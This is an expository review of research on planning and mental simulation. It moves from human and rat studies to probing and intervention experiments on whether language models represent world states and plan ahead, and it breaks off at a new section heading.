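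People adjust how much they plan ahead to what they stand to gain from it. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) multiplied the rewards by five on some trials of variants of the two-step task. People planned more on those trials in a variant where planning earned more, but not in one where it brought no advantage.

People also leave out much of the decision tree when they plan. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues had people plan short sequences of moves with gains and losses. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence when it reached a large loss, even when later gains would have made up for it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) found that people planning a route through a maze paid attention to the obstacles that mattered for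 the route and remembered the others poorly. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row, and report in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) that stronger players looked further ahead.

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) treats thinking as an action. At each point, its artificial agent can either move or stand still and run a rollout, a simulation of the moves its own policy would make. People in a similar maze thought for longer when they started further from the goal, which makes sense if longer routes need more simulation. Rats in a comparable task didn't show this relation, although their hippocampal replays resembled the agent's rollouts in other ways.

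### Simulating falling blocks

Psychologists have taken simulation most literally in studying physical judgement. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have something like the physics engine of a video game. In their account, a person judging whether a tower of blocks will fall estimates where the blocks are, with some error, runs the physics forward, and repeats this a few times with slightly different estimates. If the tower falls in four runs out of five, the person rates a fall as 80% likely.

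Battaglia and colleagues showed people towers of ten blocks and compared their ratings with this model's. The correlation was 0.92, against 0.64 for an error-free model given the blocks' exact positions. The noisy model also reproduced people's typical mistake of expecting a stable tower to fall because it looks precarious. The variation in people's answers suggested that they ran only about three to seven simulations per judgement.

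A simulation model's good fit to people's judgements doesn't prove that people simulate. Lerer, Gross and Fergus, in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016), trained a neural network on images of towers of up to four blocks. The network had no physics engine, yet its predictions for photographs of real blocks were about as accurate as people's.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that simulation suits only a small part of physical reasoning. In *The scope and limits of simulation in automated reasoning* (2016), they argue that it works best when the reasoner has precise information and wants a precise prediction, while people often reason well from very little information. If someone locks a ring in a steel box and drives the box across the country, the ring will still be in the box. To simulate this, a person would have to invent the shape of the ring and every bump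 in the road. They can get the answer directly from the rule that solid things don't pass through closed walls.

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues found a more direct problem in *Broken Physics* (2020). They showed people the start of a physical scene and asked how likely one event was, or how likely it was together with a second event. In the first experiment, with 60 people, participants consistently rated the combination as more likely than the single event. Two more experiments, with 180 and 100 people, confirmed the effect. Simulation can't consistently produce this pattern, because every run that contains both events also contains each one:

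$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(B)$$

If people ran new simulations for each question, small samples would sometimes reverse the order and make the combination seem more likely than the single event. If the true probabilities were 0.4 for the combination and 0.5 for the single event, and people ran five simulations for each, this would happen about 26% of the time. But the errors would cancel out over many people, so the average ratings would stay at 0.4 and 0.5.

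Bass, Smith and colleagues defended a weaker version of the theory in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (2021), proposing that people simulate only some of the objects in a scene. When asked about two events, people may simulate an object they would leave out if asked about only one, and including it makes that one event more likely in the simulation. This explains why people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. But if the wording of the question determines what people simulate, they aren't consulting a single faithful model of the scene, and it becomes harder to find a judgement that would count against simulation.

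### Tilting an imaginary glass

Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, discuss a problem about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one thin, that contain water to the same level. If both tilt at the same rate, which spills first? The wide one does. People often answer wrongly, but they often get it right if they simulate the tilt by closing their eyes, holding out their hands and tilting the imaginary glasses.

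They could also have worked it out. A half-full glass starts to spill when the water's surface runs from the rim to the opposite corner of the base, at an angle θ with

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\text{height}}{\text{width}}$$

The angle at which a half-full glass spills can be calculated from its shape. A glass as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees, and one of the same height but half as wide spills at about 63. So finding the angle doesn't require simulation in principle. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that simulation is necessary for a thinker who meets two conditions. First, experiments must sometimes be costly or risky, or she could tilt real glasses. Second, some of her knowledge must be opaque to her, or she could infer the answer from it. Her motor system has learned how liquids behave, but she can't state what it has learned, so she can use that knowledge only by simulating the tilt.

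A simulation can also become less opaque. Someone who imagines different water levels can discover which features matter, and Aronowitz and Lombrozo suggest that in the limit simulation turns into inference. But they are describing how simulation yields knowledge, and a person who only wants to avoid spilling the water may do better to rely on a practised movement of the wrist.

### What damage and disruption show about need

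To show that animals need simulation, researchers would have to block it and find that choices get worse. Damage to the hippocampus does make some choices worse. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately when the rewarded place kept changing. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, the lesions also made the rats look back and forth less often before they had found the reward. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, found that trained rats' choices in a version of the two-step task showed less sign of planning after a drug temporarily inactivated the region.

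But a hippocampal lesion removes the map as well as any route the animal might simulate on it, so rats that had relied on predictions stored in the hippocampus, without ever running a rollout, would do worse too. Animals can also still do some apparently demanding tasks without a working hippocampus. Another study, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, reports that they could take new routes to a goal that stayed in the same place. Other brain regions might still have simulated the route, or the animals might have headed for the goal in a learned direction.

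Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues came closer to a proper test in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (2012). They interrupted ripples in awake rats that were learning to alternate between the arms of a maze, without disrupting the place cells' normal firing. The rats did worse on choices that depended on remembering which arm they had just visited, but not on returning to the centre. So the place cells' map alone wasn't enough for these choices. But the interruptions continued throughout each session, so the lost replay might have contributed to learning, to remembering the last visit or to comparing the two arms.

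A decisive experiment would change a transition far from the choice point, prevent replay until the animal returned, and then block forward sequences only during the pause before it chose. If the animal chose correctly without the block but failed with it, simulation during that pause would be necessary for that choice in that animal. None of the experiments described here combines all three steps.

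## What language models represent about a described situation

No experimenter can read and rewrite everything in a rat's brain. With a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, a researcher who has the weights can record every number the network computes and change any of them. That makes language models easier to study than animals, provided the researcher knows what to look for.

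A user might tell a language model that a full glass is at the edge of a table and a cat is about to jump up, then ask what to do. "Move the glass" is a sensible answer, but it gives almost no information about how the model arrived at it.

### Three routes to the same answer

The model might *recall similar text*. People have written many warnings about cats and glasses, and the model may have learned that "move the glass" tends to follow descriptions like this one. This would be a policy learned from other people's advice.

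The model might *read the answer off the scene*. It would build an internal state in which the glass is full and near the edge and the cat is about to land beside it, then apply a rule like "if a breakable thing is at an edge and an animal is coming, move the thing". The answer would depend on where things are rather than on the wording, but the model would not predict what will happen.

Or the model might *roll the scene forward*. If the user does nothing, the cat lands, the glass tips over, and water and broken glass end up on the floor. If the user moves the glass, the cat lands on bare table. If the user grabs the cat, the glass survives but the user may get scratched. The model compares these outcomes and recommends the best option.

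Training on text could produce any of the three. Zhu points out that the same next-token objective can teach different things, depending on what comes before the predicted words. Predicting what somebody did from a description of their situation trains a policy, while predicting the result of an action trains a forward model.

To tell the routes apart, a tester has to change the scene.

| Change to the scene | Recall | Reading the scene | Rolling forward |
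|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has glued the glass to the table | Still "move the glass", since most of the words are the same | Correct only if the model has a rule about glue | Predicts that the glass stays put and some water may spill |
| The cat has just jumped down and is walking away | Probably the same warning | No need to hurry | No need to hurry |
| The cat will land on a newspaper, which will drag a cable, which will pull over a lamp, which will hit the glass | Little similar text to draw on | Has every object in the right place, but no rule for the arrangement | Follows the chain, with more mistakes the longer it gets |

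The last row gives the most distinctive prediction. A model that simulates the scene step by step should become less accurate as the tester adds links, because its errors compound. If the model recalls the answer instead, its accuracy should depend more on how familiar the wording is than on the number of links.

A single clever answer is weak evidence of which route a model used, because a model trained on enough text about glue may have a stored rule for it, and a tester can't easily know what was in the training data. A model can also combine routes. But the second and third routes both need a representation of the scene, which researchers have studied closely.

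### Beakers and treasure chests

Suppose a chest in a story contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although the story doesn't state this, and it would make no sense for you to take an apple out of it next. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of such unstated facts inside two language models, BART and T5.

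They used two kinds of text. One described what each beaker held at the start, then gave instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. The other came from simple text adventure games. They trained the models a little further on each kind, froze them, and then trained a linear probe to read facts about an object from the model's encoding of the words that mention it.

In the games, the probe on T5 got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, while guessing the most frequent final state got 81.8%. For beakers it scored 75.5%, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It did much worse on whole situations, where one wrong fact counts as failure, scoring 53.8% in the games and 14.3% with the beakers. So the models represented individual objects fairly well, but rarely represented the full state of the beakers correctly.

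Li and colleagues also edited the encodings. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with someone draining the first beaker and the other with someone draining the second. They then took the encoding of the first text and replaced the part about the second beaker with the matching part from the other encoding. If the encodings represent the state of each beaker, this mixture, which no text had produced, should represent both as empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed encodings.

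The paper's abstract calls this "implicit simulation of entity state". It is simulation only in a weak sense, because the text supplied every event and the model had to work out only the result. The experiments didn't test whether the models predict undescribed events. They also didn't establish whether the models' writing mistakes come from mistakes in the represented state.

### Othello-GPT

Board games allow a stricter test because the researcher knows the exact state after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may flip several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

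*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games in which each move was a random legal one. The model never saw the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made errors only 0.02% of the time.

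Linear probes for the colour of each square had errors of over 20% at every layer of Othello-GPT. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Linear probes work when they are trained on those labels, so the model did encode the information in a simple form, and the first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict black or white.

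To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe read a different disc on a single square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because later layers tended to correct a change made at only one. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 positions that a game could reach, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the edit. In 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have learned the right moves for an impossible board from similar games.

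This is good evidence for the second route, in which a network gets its answer from a representation of the present state. The task also involves a little prediction, because a move in Othello is legal only if it would flip at least one disc. The network therefore has to detect one consequence of each possible move, but it doesn't have to work out the resulting board.

Othello-GPT also doesn't seem to need to replay the game to find the present board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that a linear probe can recover the board even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer. In a single layer, the computation for each move can use the earlier moves but not the boards computed for them, so the network can't be updating a board move by move.

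*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as showing that a language model can update its representation of a changing world. But Othello-GPT is very different from a chatbot, because it was trained only on one game with exact rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) narrow this gap slightly. They tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board and had very similar internal features for it. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one network design. However, these models were also trained on Othello games for the study, so the result doesn't show how well they represent a described situation with a table, a glass and a cat.

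### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names from around the world through the Llama-2 models, which had been trained on ordinary text. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity at the end of its name. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes for time scored 0.84 for the year a historical figure died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

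A probe could roughly locate a French place even if the model stored only that the place is in France, because the probe could learn where France is from its training data. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of that data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself, with 50% expected by chance. The error rose from 7% to 16%. When they left out one borough of New York at a time, it rose from 26% to 43%, which is not far from chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geometry, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions could produce much the same result.

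They also say that such maps are not "a dynamic causal world model" in their own right. The maps show that a model stores facts about the world, such as where Paris is. A model could do this and still lose track of a situation that someone has just described, such as the one with the cat.

### A street map that doesn't fit together

A probe can find individual facts in a model without showing that they fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

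Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the game, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

Their own tests start from a theorem about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two different states can always be told apart by some sequence of moves that is possible from one and not from the other. The *compression* test takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of shortest sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and Lᵐ(s) the set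 of continuations that the model allows after route s, meaning that it gives each turn at least a 1% probability. The model's recall is

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

Suppose ten sequences are valid from the first state but not from the second. If the model makes that distinction between the two routes for only two of the sequences, its recall is 0.2.

| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
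|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low recall in the first two rows may reflect the training routes rather than a failure to represent the streets. A model trained only on shortest routes will give almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, even if it represents the street correctly. The compression score for random walks is harder to explain this way, because that model was trained on all sorts of routes, yet half the time it allowed different continuations from the same place.

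Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from that model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

The practical drawback appeared when they introduced detours, replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 66% of its trips validly, and with 10% replaced, it completed only 6%. The model trained on random walks always completed at least 51%, even with three quarters of its turns replaced.

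Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. The version trained on random games did well on both tests, while a version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Strong players, like taxi drivers, avoid most of the options the rules allow, so their records contain little information about those options. Ordinary writing probably has the same gap, since people write about cats knocking glasses over but seldom about glasses that someone has glued down.

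Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. If two sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should treat the same further clues as ruled out in both cases, which is what the compression score measures. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one arrangement but scored 0.21 on compression, and the other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. The tests measure only outputs, so they can't show whether a model's representation is incoherent or is coherent but used unreliably.

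*LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an essay from the GPT-3.5 era, argues that language models contain many implicit models of the world, but as "a bunch of fragments". The essay acknowledges that people also switch between models, and don't simulate physics to choose a restaurant. A fragment about cats and tables may be enough to answer the question about the glass. Errors are more likely when a scene combines fragments that rarely appear together.

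### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network's knowledge carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should find this easy, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

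$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search produced Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

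Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one with no prior training (0.71). In another experiment, networks with a different design, called Mamba, learned to output the whole board. They often got squares wrong, but the board they produced had the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network often recovers just "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

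MuZero's model also keeps only what its task requires. The network may still encode the whole board, as the earlier probes suggest, but not use it for a new task. Similarly, a language model might represent a glass well enough to continue a story about it but not to answer an unusual question about it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned this. The best linear prediction of position from its encodings had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for computing distances and therefore forces.

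Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates, with some noise added in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100, a probe could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With the last two, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

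A little algebra makes this less surprising. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2$$

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to compute that last term, or something equivalent, to predict well. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did before anyone had a law of gravity. The second method also gave more accurate predictions, so the network had no reason to work out the forces.

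The reply shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's law, and that the 2025 failure came partly from the set-up. Its evidence comes only from probes, and only from idealised orbits around a single sun. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted path changed, and they didn't report repeating the test on a new task. Language models are also more like the network with the long context, since they usually have a lot of earlier text to draw on. They may often be able to continue a pattern without working out what causes it.

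### Which sense of "world model" the evidence supports

These studies best support the first of the four senses of "world model", a representation of the present state. In the beaker and Othello studies, the representation also affects the model's output. However, the worlds are small, and the representation is often incomplete, especially where the training data covered only sensible behaviour.

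The evidence partly supports the second, knowledge of how actions change states. A model that represents the chest as empty after "You pick up the key" must have learned something about what picking up does. But it applied that knowledge to an event the text described. The detours and the force experiment suggest that such knowledge can fail outside familiar sequences.

The orbit network can predict a long orbit step by step, but that task involves no choice between actions. None of these studies shows a language model comparing the outcomes of alternative actions.

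In the example of the glass and the cat, the evidence makes it plausible that a model represents the scene and uses that representation to answer. To simulate the choice, the model would have to apply its knowledge to a jump that hasn't happened yet, once with the glass at the edge and once with the glass moved, and keep the two results separate.

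## Whether language models look ahead before they write

A language model writes one token at a time. It produces each token with one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output, then adds the token to the text and runs again. Later passes can read the activity of earlier ones, so what the network computes at one point in a text can influence what it writes afterwards. A model that simulated a situation without writing anything down would have to do so in this internal activity.

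In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes and found that it has some idea where its sentence is going. They had expected the opposite, which is a natural guess because training mostly rewards a model for predicting the next token.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the next line. To find out whether the model picked a rhyme before writing the second line or only when it reached the end, the researchers broke the network's activity down into *features*, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept, and traced which ones led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

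The researchers then changed the model's planned rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into unrelated poems. After one such edit, the model continued a poem about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break.

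This is good causal evidence that the model can pick a word in advance and write towards it. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this result into a two-part definition. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. For example, if a model that has read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and later writes "Austin" because of that representation, it is planning forward. It is planning backward only if the representation also causes it to write "is" first, which is unlikely, since "is" can be predicted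 without knowing the capital.

Some of this behaviour is widespread. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in a model's activity between lines that call for one rhyme and lines that call for another, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. A similar method worked for questions with a one-word answer, where a model that is going to say "elephant" has to write "an" first.

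### Planning and model size

Choosing between "a" and "an" is about the simplest planning task there is, and small models fail it. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five nearly always wrote "a" where it was right, but the two smallest also wrote it wherever "an" was right. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

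The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had computed the answer. In a related task about counting dogs, they calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

When Hanna and Ameisen removed the features for the planned word, models that had correctly written "an" became less likely to do so. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features didn't help. So the mid-sized models had a rudimentary form of the mechanism, but it was often too weak to outweigh their tendency to write "a".

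The dog sentences make it less likely that "an accountant" is a single stock phrase to the model, which it could produce without planning. The phrase "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase, and the models that got it right used planning features there too.

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the results were mostly negative. The researchers had the Qwen models complete 985 first lines, and the largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the second lines written under this influence and asked the model, still under the same influence, to finish them. It found the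 new rhyme no more often than when given its original line, so the changes to the line had not made it suit the new rhyme any better.

Tracing the features showed that the larger Qwen models usually do little planning when they begin the second line. Instead, near the end of that line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and then pick a word that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. When a model fails to predict "an" during training, the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text it has written does have to continue from its mistakes, so it might learn to plan more.

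### Where the plan sits

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where in the text a model stores its rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest model of each family and in Gemma models of every size. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone, so the models don't keep this kind of advance information about every later word.

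They then tested whether the models use the information the probes found. They copied activity from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright", as Jenner and colleagues had done with chess positions. If the activity at the line break determines the rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear".

Gemma-3-27B was the only model whose rhyme depended on the activity at the line break. Copying that activity in layer 33 of 62 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In every other model, the effect at the line break was close to zero. Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, since copying the activity at that word did change the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama's largest model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma's and its rhyme still didn't depend on the line break.

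In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads passed along that path, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the full effect. These numbers are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is large.

The test counts any word that rhymes with the new ending as a success, so it doesn't show whether Gemma has already chosen a specific word or only a rhyme sound. The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence on this point because they inserted particular words.

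A researcher who stopped after probing would have credited several other models with a plan at the line break too.

### Planning some answers and improvising others

A model may plan in one task and not in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call a model's behaviour planning if it passes two tests. First, a feature active at an early position must promote some later token. Second, suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token appears, they call the behaviour improvisation.

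Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This rhymes, but no feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to") combined to produce it. So one model can complete a couplet by planning and another by improvising, and readers can't tell which method was used from the finished poem.

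The same small model did plan some of its code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. While the model was writing a comma, features were already promoting the "1" that would later select the second item, since programmers count from 0. When researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 coding tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Sometimes the later token had already appeared in the question, so the model might just have been repeating it. In other cases, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, so those results are weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

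The researchers also compared the model with its *base* version, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planned tasks would have been about 1 in 78. But the planned tasks may have been harder. In one case, the base model was planning towards two formulas at once, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, the model wrote the right one. Training on instructions therefore seems to improve how the model chooses among plans it could already make.

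### How far ahead the information reaches

Planning one word is a modest achievement compared with planning a route. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a network's activity reaches, in small models that they trained on artificial tasks. They compressed the activity into a limited set of codes and calculated the *mutual information* between a code *A* for the activity before the model starts to answer and a code *B* for its state when it writes a later token:

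$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing *A* tells you nothing about *B*, and it grows the more *A* tells you.

For sentences from an invented grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It lasted much longer in a path-finding task, where the model read a list of connections and had to write a route from a start to a goal. On short routes with two stops between the start and the goal, the early activity contained more information about the second stop than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. Another possible explanation is that the stop just before the goal is easier to determine.

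They also asked whether the model keeps track of a good route that it doesn't take. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no stops in common. They divided the information about the unused correct route by the information about the decoy:

$$\frac{I(\text{early activity};\ \text{unused correct route})}{I(\text{early activity};\ \text{decoy})}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the unused route left no more trace than the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.60 on short routes, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 1.45 on longer ones, where it was right 60% of the time.

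So the model's activity contains information about more than one solution, which a planner that compares options would need. But a network could produce the same ratio without comparing options, for instance by marking every stop that leads to the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't edit the activity, so their results can't show whether information about the unused route influences the answer.

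At the scale of paragraphs, the information is vaguer. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct upcoming paragraphs from the activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, at the preceding paragraph break. In one method, they inserted the activity into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activity to an encoding of the paragraph's meaning. They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the real paragraph, with a maximum score of 1.

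| Source of the reconstruction | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt, no information | 0.20 |
| Activity inserted into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activity | 0.55 |
| Model rewrites the paragraph from the full text before it | 0.82 |

The activity at the break was about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map usually recovered the general subject, but it matched the details at least moderately well in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the inserted activity. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole answer before the model began writing yielded little beyond the subject.

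In another model, Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the next paragraph was barely detectable until the paragraph break. Over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity to the coming paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break and 0.48 at it. The model apparently processed mainly the current paragraph until it reached the break, then began processing the next topic.

Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning if they can decode information about later text before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen reject this standard. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could decode much of the later output because it is so predictable, but continuing the series takes no planning.

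### Useful now and predictive later

The number series illustrates a more general problem. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations of why a network's activity predicts later text. On the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the network computes some information that helps with later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the next one. On the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful for later tokens too. For example, a model in the middle of a story about a storm needs to represent the storm to predict the next word. A probe can use the same representation to predict that "thunder" is coming, though the network did nothing to prepare for it.

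To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which doesn't reward a model for work at one position that helps at a later one. If ordinary models do much pre-caching, myopic ones should perform clearly worse. On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, a transformer learned to pre-cache. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in smaller models, though pre-caching became more important as models grew.

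This rival account weakens the evidence from probes and mutual information much more than the evidence from interventions. If a representation of "thunder" were only a by-product, suppressing it early shouldn't make a model rewrite the whole sentence to end differently.

The two accounts also overlap. When a model is about to write "an accountant", representing "accountant" helps it choose the next token, "an". This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it doesn't have to be pre-caching by Wu and colleagues' definition, because the representation is useful immediately. Backward planning always has this immediate benefit, since the planned word affects what comes before it. The breadcrumbs result therefore suggests that language models seldom compute information that is useful only later, not that they never plan. A long internal simulation might produce just that kind of information.

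### A target is not a forecast

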